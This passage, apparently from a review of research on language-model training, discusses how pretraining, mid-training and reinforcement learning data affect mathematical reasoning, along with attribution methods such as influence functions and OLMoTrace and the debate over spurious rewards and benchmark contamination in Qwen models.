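A model can also write its own mid-training data. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) started with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had tuned to follow instructions. They gave it GSM8K training questions and descriptions of problem-solving approaches from the mathematician George Pólya, such as working backwards or solving a simpler problem first. For each question and approach, the model wrote 128 attempts. The researchers discarded the wrong answers, used a second model to pick the attempt that best followed the approach, and trained the Llama model on up to 64 different solutions per question.

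Their argument for this variety concerns how reinforcement learning changes the probability of the next token. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 1 − *ε*. If that token appears in an attempt, a single update changes its probability by about

*ηAε*²

where *η* is the learning rate and *A* measures how much better the attempt did than expected. If the model instead divides its probability equally among *N* tokens, the change is about

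*ηA* × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*)

With *ε* = 0.01, the first expression gives 0.0001*ηA*. With four equally likely tokens, the second gives 0.1875*ηA*, nearly 2,000 times as much. A model that puts almost all its probability on one way to begin a solution therefore learns little from each attempt, whereas a model that spreads its probability over several approaches can shift towards another when an attempt fails.

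The results partly support this. The figures below are average pass@64 scores on six mathematics tests.

| Approaches per question in mid-training | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No mid-training | 46.3 | 44.2 |
| 16 | 47.7 | 48.1 |
| 64 | 48.2 | 47.6 |

Without mid-training, reinforcement learning reduced the number of problems the model could solve in 64 attempts (pass@64). Mid-training on several approaches largely prevented this loss, but reinforcement learning then barely raised pass@64. Mid-training helped mostly by preserving the model's range of solutions.

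RRV and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning led the model to combine approaches within one solution. On the 2024 AIME, the share of solutions that combined approaches rose from 23.3% to 56.7% after mid-training with 16 approaches. They used another model to label one solution to each of the 30 problems, so this is a rise from 7 solutions to 17.

The variety of approaches to each question also seems to matter more than the number of questions. A dataset with 16 approaches to each of 463 questions gave scores about 7% higher, in relative terms, than one of the same size with a single solution to each of 7,408 questions.

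When RRV and colleagues used solutions that followed the approaches but reached wrong answers, the model did worse on all six tests than with reinforcement learning alone. Gandhi and colleagues, however, had found that wrong answers did no harm. The type of problem may explain why the results differed. A failed search in Countdown can still show useful habits, but a wrong answer to a grade-school word problem in GSM8K often means the model misread the question or made a mistake in the working. The traces also came from different models, with Claude writing those for Countdown and Llama writing its own for GSM8K.

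RRV and colleagues also tested their models on reasoning about stories, after training them only on mathematics. Accuracy on murder mysteries was 57.4% with 64 approaches and 53.2% with reinforcement learning alone. The gap was larger in assigning people to suitable jobs, at 38.6% against 23.5%, but almost disappeared in tracking where characters believe objects to be. Practice with several approaches to arithmetic can thus help with some problems outside mathematics, although each question about these stories still has one correct answer.

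## Models trained from scratch on fully controlled data

Several groups have trained their own models from scratch to avoid uncertainty about undisclosed training data. They choose all the data, so they can leave a skill out of pretraining, add it later and attribute the resulting difference to that change. These runs are expensive, and most of the models have a billion parameters or fewer. Some were trained only on synthetic problems.

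### Arithmetic problems with a known structure

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters on word problems written by a program. The program generates a graph of quantities that depend on each other through addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. It then names the quantities after things in a zoo, a film festival or a group of schools, so the same arithmetic can appear in several settings. The number of operations measures a problem's difficulty.

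One of their examples concerns schools in three towns. In simplified form:

- Westhaven has 3 high schools, 3 elementary schools and 2 medical schools.
- Brightford has as many medical schools as Westhaven has schools of all kinds.
- Evervale has twice as many medical schools as Brightford.
- Evervale's elementary schools equal its high schools plus Westhaven's medical schools.
- Evervale has 22 schools in total. How many are high schools?

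Westhaven has 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 schools, so Brightford has 8 medical schools and Evervale has 16. If Evervale has *x* high schools, it has *x* + 2 elementary schools. Then *x* + (*x* + 2) + 16 = 22, so *x* = 2. The problem omits the fact that a town's total is the sum of its three kinds of school, so the model has to supply that step. The original also includes two numbers for Brightford that the solution doesn't need.

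The program can check every step against the graph. Zhang and colleagues count an attempt as correct only if all the steps and the final answer are right. They pretrained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they know that any problem with 11 or more is harder than any in the pretraining data.

### Does reinforcement learning create ability or amplify it?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what a model can already do. Models trained with it did better with a single attempt (pass@1), but their lead shrank with more attempts, and the base models eventually matched or beat them.

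Zhang and colleagues found that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the difficulty of the problems. In each run, they trained the model on 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7 to 10 operations, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20. Whichever range they used, pass@1 rose on test problems with 2 to 10 operations but pass@128 did not, because the base model already solved nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts, leaving almost no room for improvement.

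On harder tests, results depended on the choice of training problems. The base model could occasionally solve problems with 11 to 14 operations. Training on these consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42%, on the same range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Since the model needs some successes to learn from, Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that it usually fails on the first attempt but can solve in many attempts.

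This explains much of the disagreement, because Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and code, which pretraining already covers well. But as with Granite's programming problems in *PRISM*, the base model may already have had a small chance of success. A success rate of one in 10,000 attempts gives a pass@128 of only about 1.3%. The difference between creating an ability and amplifying one so rare would hardly matter to anyone using the model.

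Reasoning can be studied more closely in chess, because a program can check each move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the models only when they got every move in a puzzle right. On easy puzzles, this mainly made the model more likely to play correct moves it already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could lead the model to play correct moves it had almost never chosen before, but it also made some wrong moves more likely.

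Both effects therefore occurred in the same training. They help explain why pass@1 kept rising while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models and sometimes fell. More pretraining often raised pass@16 further than spending the same compute on reinforcement learning. For pass@1, the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning depended on the total budget, rising from 5% to 32% in the 20-million-parameter model as the budget grew. Shen and colleagues found a similar dependence on pretraining in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text, where checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning and did better after it.

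### How much pretraining has to supply

Reinforcement learning also requires the model to have some familiarity with the subject. To measure how much, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems of 2 to 20 operations in one setting, plus varying amounts of text from a second setting that contained only the simplest problems, with two operations each. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on both settings equally, at every level of difficulty.

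When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model did not learn to solve problems there. With 1%, it learned to solve even problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. The pretraining data contained no long solutions in that setting, so the model must have combined the simple steps it had learned there with patterns from the first setting. Many of its correct solutions to the harder problems also had structures unlike those in the first setting.

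This suggests to developers that a little basic material on many subjects may be more useful than a lot of difficult material on a few. But 1% of 10 billion tokens is still 100 million, which is a lot of text about two-step sums. The two settings also use the same arithmetic and differ mainly in their nouns. Moving from algebra to contract law requires new concepts and new standards for a good argument, and this experiment doesn't measure how much text a model would need for that.

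### Which pretraining format survives

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) examined what reinforcement learning amplifies when pretraining data contains several ways to solve the same problems. They trained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical web pages, code and up to three sets of solved problems. TinyGSM has short Python solutions, OpenMathInstruct1 has code in a different style, and OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in ordinary prose. Because these formats are easy to recognise, Zhao and colleagues could see which set each answer resembled.

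The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K questions. Within one pass over the questions, the smaller model wrote nearly all its answers in the TinyGSM format. Its accuracy rose most during the same period, but its pass@64 was slightly lower by the end. The larger model was trained on the same data but settled on prose, even though prose had been its rarest format and its TinyGSM answers had been more accurate at the start. Predicting the larger model's format from tests on the smaller model alone would therefore have given the wrong answer.

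The model doesn't always converge on the best format. One 150-million-parameter model, pretrained on four passes through OpenMathInstruct1, began with 62% of its answers in that dataset's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, then switched to TinyGSM's format. Another, pretrained on eight passes, began with similar proportions but converged on OpenMathInstruct1's format and finished with lower accuracy. In other runs, a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model preserved some variety, keeping pass@64 stable and leaving pass@1 about the same.

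Zhao and colleagues also tested the larger models on MATH-500, whose problems are harder than the GSM8K questions used in reinforcement learning. The figures are pass@1 scores.

| Solved problems in pretraining | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 four times | 8.6 | 12.6 |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4 | 43.6 |
| All three sets | 33.4 | 43.8 |

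Reinforcement learning on easy questions also helped with harder ones, so the model learned more than how to answer GSM8K. But adding OpenMathInstruct2 to TinyGSM in pretraining had already raised the score by nearly 29 points, almost three times the largest gain from reinforcement learning. Part of that advantage comes from similarity to the test, because many of OpenMathInstruct2's problems were generated from MATH's training set. A much stronger model also wrote its solutions.

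### Mid-training or more reinforcement learning?

To compare the two stages fairly, Zhang and colleagues converted the cost of reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens:

equivalent tokens ≈ 5/3 × problems × attempts per problem × tokens per attempt

One problem in reinforcement learning, with six attempts of 2,048 tokens each, takes as much compute as 20,480 tokens of mid-training. The experiments split a fixed compute budget between the two stages in five ways, from mid-training only to reinforcement learning only. Both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations.

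On that range, spending 80% of the budget on mid-training and 20% on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, the reverse split did best. Combining the stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on these harder problems, so some mid-training helped even when most of the budget went to reinforcement learning.

In mid-training the model trains on complete, correct solutions, whereas in reinforcement learning it receives only a signal of whether its own attempt succeeded. The 10.8% may partly reflect the extra information in those solutions. Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers also raised pass@1 by 4 to 5% on the harder problems. Outside artificial tasks, developers seldom have a program that can identify every correct step.

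### Reasoning data from the start of pretraining

In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA tested whether fine-tuning can make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. It worked at a scale closer to that of commercial models, training four models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. One was trained only on the general corpus, which includes mathematics and code. For the other three, a fifth of the tokens came from reasoning data in question-and-answer form.

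They used two collections. The large, varied one had 336 billion tokens covering mathematics, code, science and general reasoning, with answers averaging about 550 tokens. The small one had 1.2 million carefully selected examples, mostly mathematics, with traces averaging over 10,000 tokens. All four models then had the same fine-tuning on the small collection. The two columns of scores come from different tests, so scores can only be compared within a column.

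| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| Small collection of long traces | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied collection | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Adding the long traces to the large collection did not change scores at first but raised them by about 4 points after fine-tuning. As in OctoThinker, base-model scores did not predict which model would improve most later.

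The advantage of early reasoning data shrank slightly during reinforcement learning, contrary to Akter and colleagues' conclusion that it grows at every stage. On the eight tests they report both before and after reinforcement learning, the model with both collections led the model with neither by 20.8 points after fine-tuning and by 18.7 after reinforcement learning. The stronger model's average barely changed, going from 56.9 to 56.7.

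The claim that later training cannot catch up is also stronger than the evidence. Akter and colleagues doubled the fine-tuning for the model without early reasoning data, and it scored 34.0, still below the 37.3 of the weakest model with early reasoning data. But the early reasoning data came to 200 billion tokens. Fine-tuning used 4.8 million samples, or roughly 48 billion tokens if each had about 10,000, so doubling it would give only 96 billion. The other models had therefore still trained on more than twice as much reasoning data in total, and the experiment does not separate the effect of training on it early from the effect of training on more of it.

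The baseline model's MMLU score fell from 61.7 after pretraining to 52.1 after fine-tuning and 41.1 after reinforcement learning. It scored 15.9 on GPQA Diamond after fine-tuning, worse than guessing, so it may have had trouble finishing its answers or putting them in the expected form. If so, post-training caused part of its deficit in science, and a different fine-tuning recipe might have reduced that deficit.

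The results on variety and quality are similarly complicated. In pretraining, the large collection beat the small one by 9 points. In fine-tuning, the three models with early reasoning data averaged 45.0 with the small collection and 31.5 with the large one. Akter and colleagues recommend variety in pretraining and quality in fine-tuning. However, the small collection holds only about 12 billion tokens, so filling a fifth of pretraining would mean repeating it about 16 times. Its weaker performance in pretraining may be due to repetition as much as to a lack of variety.

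Part of what they call quality is length. Keeping only the answers longer than 4,096 tokens, about 2% of the large collection, raised the average score after fine-tuning from 32.8 to 42.7 but lowered the instruction-following score from 57.6 to 39.9. Long traces suit competition mathematics, but a developer who cares more about instruction following might prefer the original collection.

### Mid-training as a bridge

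Early reasoning data may help because it makes the later change of material less abrupt. Liu and colleagues propose this explanation for mid-training: a good mixture lies between general web text and the target, so the model has less to change during fine-tuning. They tested the idea on models pretrained on C4, using a simple measure of how close two datasets are:

proximity = 0.4 × cosine similarity + 0.3 × Jaccard similarity + 0.3 × Jensen–Shannon similarity

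All three parts compare individual tokens. The first and third compare how often each token occurs, and the Jaccard similarity compares the vocabularies. The proximity advantage of a mid-training mixture is then

proximity(mixture, target) − proximity(C4, target)

As an invented example, if a mixture with some code has a proximity of 0.5 to a set of Python programs and C4 has a proximity of 0.3, the mixture's advantage is 0.2. Mixtures with a larger advantage generally led to lower loss after fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.87 for models with 70 million parameters and weaker for larger models.

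Liu and colleagues found nearly all of the gains in code and mathematics, the domains that differ most from web text. In the 1-billion-parameter model, a mixture with 20% code reduced the loss on Python after fine-tuning from 2.174 to 1.888, and one with 12% mathematics reduced the loss on GSM8K from 0.942 to 0.851. No mixture changed the loss on science questions or general instructions by more than 0.02.

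This fits the emphasis on technical subjects in open mid-training mixtures, but the measure captures little about reasoning, since shuffling the words of a proof would leave its score unchanged. Most ethical arguments use everyday words, so they would count as close to web text even if careful ones were rare on the web. The measure would then predict little benefit from adding them, regardless of their quality.

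Liu and colleagues also use the bridge to explain why mid-training reduces forgetting. Suppose fine-tuning takes small steps of size *η*, and write *J*_G for the loss on general text and *J*_T for the loss on the target. The rise in *J*_G is at most

−*η* Σ (∇*J*_G · ∇*J*_T) + *Lη* (*J*_T at the start − lowest possible *J*_T)

where the sum runs over all the steps and *L* limits how quickly the slope of *J*_G can change. The first term is large when steps that help with the target harm general prediction. The second depends on how much the model still has to learn, and suitable mid-training reduces it. This is only an upper limit, and it assumes a simpler training algorithm than the AdamW that Liu and colleagues actually used. Their measurements mostly agree with it. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the 1-billion-parameter model's loss on web text was 3.134 without mathematical mid-training and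 3.018 with it.

The timing of code data made a large difference. A mixture with 80% code gave the best result when it began after 12 billion of the 128 billion training tokens, but when it began after 105 billion, it did much worse than a mixture with 10%. A model with 10% code from 42 billion tokens onwards predicted code better than one with 30% from 84 billion onwards, even though it trained on less code (about 9 billion tokens, compared with about 13 billion).

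Liu and colleagues suggest that models become less able to adapt as pretraining goes on. A simpler explanation is that the learning rate followed a fixed decline and had fallen to about a tenth of its peak by 105 billion tokens, so late data could change the parameters much less. Timing also complicates their finding that mixed data beats purely specialised data, since the mixed code was introduced at about 13 billion tokens and the pure code at 83 billion. The experiments stopped at fine-tuning and measured only loss, so they can't show whether a closer mixture improves reasoning after reinforcement learning.

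### Training without separate stages

If abrupt changes of data cause forgetting, developers could try to remove the boundaries between stages altogether. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, do this by treating the model's successful attempts as another kind of training text. For every source, training minimises

−Σ *w* × log *p*(token | preceding tokens)

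where *w* is the weight of each token. Tokens in ordinary text have a weight of 1. For the model's own answers, wrong attempts have a weight of 0 and correct ones a weight of 1 divided by the share of attempts that succeeded. If 4 out of 16 attempts at a puzzle are right, each of the four has a weight of 4, so rare successes count for more. Web text, worked solutions and the model's own answers can then appear in the same batch.

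Song and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of general text and 510 million tokens of worked puzzles, and used reinforcement learning to train them on new combinations of the puzzles' reasoning steps. In the staged version, the worked puzzles came after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. In the unified version, they appeared near the end of pretraining and again during reinforcement learning.

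The best unified models were more accurate, including on puzzles larger than any they had trained on. They also showed less forgetting before reinforcement learning, predicting general text about as well as a model trained without puzzles, while the staged models did clearly worse. But the staged method was more accurate at intermediate compute budgets. Song and colleagues also compared the best of about 25 unified set-ups with the best of only six staged ones, which gave the unified method more chances to do well.

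A test with ordinary data gave more mixed results. Song and colleagues trained a 760-million-parameter model with reinforcement learning on mathematics while keeping up to 5% mid-training text in the mixture. Mathematical accuracy barely changed, coding accuracy fell, and the model retained more of what it had learned in mid-training. After further reinforcement learning on code, the models that had kept the mixture overtook the staged model on both coding tests.

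These results challenge the usual boundaries between training stages more than the idea of ordering data, because the unified models were still trained mostly on general text first and on puzzles last. Song and colleagues acknowledge that adapting a finished model to a new task will require separate training.

### Where the results conflict

Akter and colleagues say that post-training cannot replace early reasoning data, but Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 became very good at mathematics without any thinking traces before reinforcement learning. MAI-Thinking-1 was far larger, so both results may hold under their own conditions, but they show that reasoning traces do not always have to come early. OctoThinker also shows this, since Llama largely caught up with Qwen after pretraining had ended.

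The studies also disagree about whether varied training data helps. In *Echo Chamber*, repeating TinyGSM up to eight times steadily improved the 150-million-parameter model's GSM8K results, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that repeating selected data may help more than adding different datasets. Akter and colleagues found that adding different datasets helped more, but they used a larger model and a wider range of tests. The range of tests may explain some of the disagreement, since a narrow dataset can be the best preparation for one narrow test. Small models may also benefit from a single simple format, while larger ones can learn several.

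Every experiment here that included reinforcement learning used tasks whose answers a program could check. Zhang and colleagues could tell whether a 20-step solution was correct because they had built the problem from its solution. Nobody can build a dispute about a promise or a medical decision this way, because nobody knows in advance which considerations belong in the solution. Controlled training could still help with such questions. For example, researchers could add worked ethical cases to one model's pretraining data and leave them out of another's, but people or another model would have to judge the answers.

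## Tracing reasoning back to training documents

Controlled training experiments give the clearest evidence about cause, but each comparison requires training another model. Attribution methods start with a trained model and one of its answers, and estimate which training documents made that answer more likely. They can suggest causes that researchers hadn't thought to test, but confirming one usually still requires retraining.

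### Influence functions

Nobody can afford to run a separate ablation for each of billions of documents. An influence function instead uses the finished model to estimate how the probability of an answer would change if the document had slightly more weight in training:

influence = ∇*L*(answer)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(document)

Here *L* is the loss on a piece of text, and its gradient ∇*L* lists how much the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. If the answer and the document have similar gradients, training on the document makes the answer more probable, and the score is usually positive. The Hessian *H* describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the parameters change. Its inverse gives more weight to parameters that can change without making predictions on other text much worse.

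In an invented example, a model has two parameters, an answer has gradient (1, 3) and a document has gradient (2, 1). If the curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, the document's influence on the answer is (1 × 2) ÷ 4 + (3 × 1) ÷ 1 = 3.5, of which 3 comes from the second parameter.

In a model with billions of parameters, *H* has a row and a column for each one, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues did so for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). The link between an answer and its most influential documents was more abstract in larger models. But influence fell almost to zero when key phrases appeared in the opposite order.

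### Facts and methods

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied influence functions to reasoning in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and gave each 40 factual questions and 40 simple math questions. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slopes of lines. Ranking all the pretraining data would have taken about as much compute as pretraining, so they ranked a sample of 5 million passages, or about 2.5 billion tokens.

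| Result | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the 500 most influential passages | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the 500 most influential passages | 2 questions | None |
| Slope questions with a suitable method in the 100 most influential passages | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

One highly influential passage was a JavaScript function that calculates a slope from any two points. Passages that influenced the answer to one mathematical question also tended to influence answers to others of the same type, while the answers to most factual questions each depended on different passages. Control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning mostly did not show this overlap. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned general procedures from the data and were not simply retrieving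 answers.

The contrast in the table partly reflects what the sample contained. When the researchers searched part of it, they found a complete answer to only one of the 20 arithmetic questions, and an answer that is hardly present can't rank highly. The individual steps are better evidence, because for 13 of the 20 questions the search found passages that contained the answer to a step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but had not ranked among the 500 most influential.

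Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that rare passages outside the sample may also have mattered more than anything in it. They left out fine-tuning data, although fine-tuned versions of the models wrote the answers, and they treated the attention layers as fixed. They chose types of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time, so the results may not hold for hard mathematics, or for reasoning in law or ethics. Outsiders cannot repeat the full study because the data is proprietary.

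### How reliable are influence scores?

Ruis and colleagues tested their method on fine-tuning data. Removing the most influential examples and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did. They could not run this test on pretraining data.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested influence functions on small models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers removed every sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, and trained a second model on the remaining text. If only the first model preferred the correct sentence, it had probably learned the fact or pattern from the removed text. They then checked whether influence functions ranked that text highly. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern.

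There are theoretical reasons for caution too. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with language models. The effect of removing one document can also vary with the random seed. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the method performed poorly in most of their tests. They argue that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily produce a corresponding change in its behaviour.

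Repetition in training data is a particular problem for studies of reasoning. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) used invented facts and rules so that the true source was always known, and found that redundant documents made attribution less accurate. If thousands of pages explain how to calculate a slope, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may get a low influence score even though the model depends on them as a group. Ruis and colleagues found that single passages had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones and took this as a sign of generalisation, but heavy repetition of common methods could produce the same pattern.

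### Word-for-word matches

Text matching takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the training data of Ai2's models for exact matches to parts of a model's answer. For OLMo 2 32B, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens from all stages of training. Its index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so the tool can quickly find the longest match from any point in the answer. It then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products. These matches tend to be long or unusual. For a typical answer of 458 tokens, the tool keeps 23 matches, and the whole search takes about four and a half seconds.

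Tracing reasoning back to training documents requires access to the complete training data. In one example, OLMo correctly answered a combinatorics problem from the 2024 AIME. A line of its working, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 items from 10, appears word for word in the post-training data. The match proves that the model trained on a document containing that line, but not that the document caused the answer, because the formula is common and the model might have done the same calculation without seeing that document. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against assuming that a matching document caused the model's output.

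The lack of a match also doesn't show that an answer is original. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on programs with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on seven-token snippets but often failed to rank the true source first for snippets longer than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupts the match.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to compare moral judgements by OLMo 2 32B with its training data. Little of the text matched. Of the tokens that did, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. A decision is probably much shorter than the reasoning before it, so it would contain few matches in any case. The gap is therefore only weak evidence that the model's decisions depend less on training text than its arguments do.

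### Why random rewards improved Qwen

Tracing is also useful when a training result makes no sense by itself. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, some of which gave the model no useful guidance. The model initially scored 49.4 on MATH500.

| What the reward depended on | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
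| Agreement with the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Agreement with a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse when the rewards were random or wrong. Shao and colleagues looked to behavior learned in pretraining to explain why Qwen differed. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually rose to over 95%.

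To test whether the habit of writing code mattered, they made Qwen begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python". This alone raised its score by 15 points, while a Llama model given the same opening lost 21.6 points. When they rewarded only boxed answers that contained no Python, Qwen stopped improving. But rewarding wrong answers under the same restriction still improved its MATH500 score, so code was not the whole explanation.

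Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards can strengthen existing habits because of a safety limit in the training algorithm. Without it, the rewards should cancel out on average, since the algorithm compares each attempt with others at the same problem. The limit typically stops a token's probability from rising by more than 20% at a time. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012, but for one at 0.85 the ceiling would be 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, the limit doesn't restrict increases for tokens the model already strongly favors.

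Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs the limit affected at most 0.2% of Qwen's tokens, and scores often rose when they switched it off. Shao and colleagues had found that runs without the limit improved or declined by chance.

### Memory or skill?

The rival explanation is that Qwen's training data already contained the MATH500 test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. Neither model completed any problems from LiveMathBench, which is a newer set. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only rewards for correct answers steadily improved performance. Much of Qwen's apparent gain on MATH500 came from adapting to the chat format, since the model scored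 far higher without that format even before it was trained with rewards.

This is strong evidence that MATH500 problems were in Qwen's training data. Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME, but no useless reward added more than 4.5 points on the 2025 exam, which was written after the models' training data cutoff. The arithmetic test is less decisive because its problems are long expressions with answers such as 6490.42220471333. Random rewards may have failed there because Qwen was bad at the task, rather than because it had no memorized answers to recall.

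Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, separated these possibilities with puzzles about invented mathematical operations. Neither Qwen nor Llama could complete the puzzles from partial text, so contamination was unlikely. Random rewards still raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 27.2 to 53.6 and Llama's from 60.4 to 69.2. On ciphers, which both models solved poorly, random rewards lowered the scores. The researchers conclude that uninformative rewards help when a model can already do a task but does it unreliably. Correct rewards did better throughout, raising Qwen to 82.4 and Llama to 76.0 on the invented operations.

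*Exploration vs Exploitation* likewise reports gains from random rewards in a Llama model trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1. Its authors say this rules out contamination as the explanation, but they also say that both the original Llama and R1 show contamination on MATH500. Their mathematical account has a gap as well. If *n* of *G* attempts are correct, random rewards cost the correct attempts an expected advantage of

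*n*(*G* − *n*) ÷ *G*

which is exactly the advantage that accurate rewards would have given them. On average, then, random rewards carry no information about correctness. The formula helps explain why training is steadier for models that are usually right, but not why their scores rise.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorization inside Qwen. As training with wrong rewards continued, the MATH500 answers became more predictable to the model, but the full text, including the questions, became less so. For Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. Adjusting certain neurons in Qwen's middle layers could raise or lower its performance on contaminated tests. However, the researchers treated every question that Qwen got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, and Qwen may have improved on some of those because of format or code.

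The most recent work uses models whose training data is public. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained different OLMo 2 checkpoints on the same attempts with the same random rewards, and the results still depended on the checkpoint. What a model has already learned in pretraining or mid-training therefore affects the results, separately from the quality of the attempts it trains on. Ai2 also removed overlaps with pretraining and mid-training data from the reinforcement learning questions it released for Olmo 3, so that others can study this effect without leaked answers.

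These studies narrow the dispute but don't settle it. Contamination probably explains much of Qwen's gain on MATH500, but random rewards can also bring out skills on problems a model has never seen. Neither explanation implies that the rewards taught it new mathematics. When a model's training data is secret, it may get harder to tell whether contamination explains a gain, because reinforcement learning can hide contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on test questions. A detector at first scored 91.5% at telling leaked questions from others, where guessing would score 50%, but after 280 steps of reinforcement learning it did little better than chance.

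### Choosing data by influence

If tracing can identify useful documents, developers might use it to select training data. Matlin and colleagues argue that they should, but that a high score for past influence is not enough reason to choose a document. A model may have nothing more to learn from a document that once helped it, and a harder document may become useful only later in training.

Coalson and colleagues tried to make a small model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores reflected common function words and odd tokens in harmless text as well as toxic passages. When they instead scored individual tokens and discouraged the model from learning the harmful ones, toxicity fell to between a quarter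 and a tenth of its earlier level.

Tracing and ablation results for code can seem to conflict. Ruis and colleagues found that Stack Exchange supplied ten times as many of the top-ranked passages for mathematical questions as its share of the data would predict, and other code sources supplied twice as many. But these sources were also over-represented among the passages that made the answers less likely, so the ranking doesn't show that more code would help. The ranking also doesn't account for the data that extra code would displace, which is one reason standalone programs can rank highly in tracing even though removing them raised mathematics scores in one large ablation. The prominence of Stack Exchange fits the ablation evidence better, since its pages combine code with explanation.

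Matlin and colleagues propose using tracing to find a property that influential documents share, such as worked steps, and then selecting new text by that property. Developers would compare the result with cheaper filters at the same total cost, including the cost of tracing. The proposal includes no new experiments, so we don't yet know whether the benefits of tracing would justify its cost.

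## The case for other kinds of reasoning data

Nearly all the evidence concerns mathematics, code and science, because those are the subjects developers test. A model that does well on them may still be poor at interpreting a contract or answering "I don't know" when it should. The argument for choosing other data has five steps, some with much stronger evidence than others.

1. The composition of training data affects how a model reasons. Researchers have tested this well for technical tasks. For example, traces with backtracking helped Llama improve at Countdown, and science data in mid-training raised later science scores.
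2. Developers choose data by its effect on chosen tests. Their own reports document this.
3. Most of those tests are technical, with answers a program can check. The reports document this too.
4. Skill in technical reasoning carries over only partly to other subjects. Researchers have tested this, with conflicting results.
5. Data from other subjects, or in other styles of reasoning, would therefore serve other aims better. There is some experimental support for this on exam questions in subjects such as law. The experiments described here don't test it for ethical judgement, forecasting or admitting doubt, where it remains an inference.

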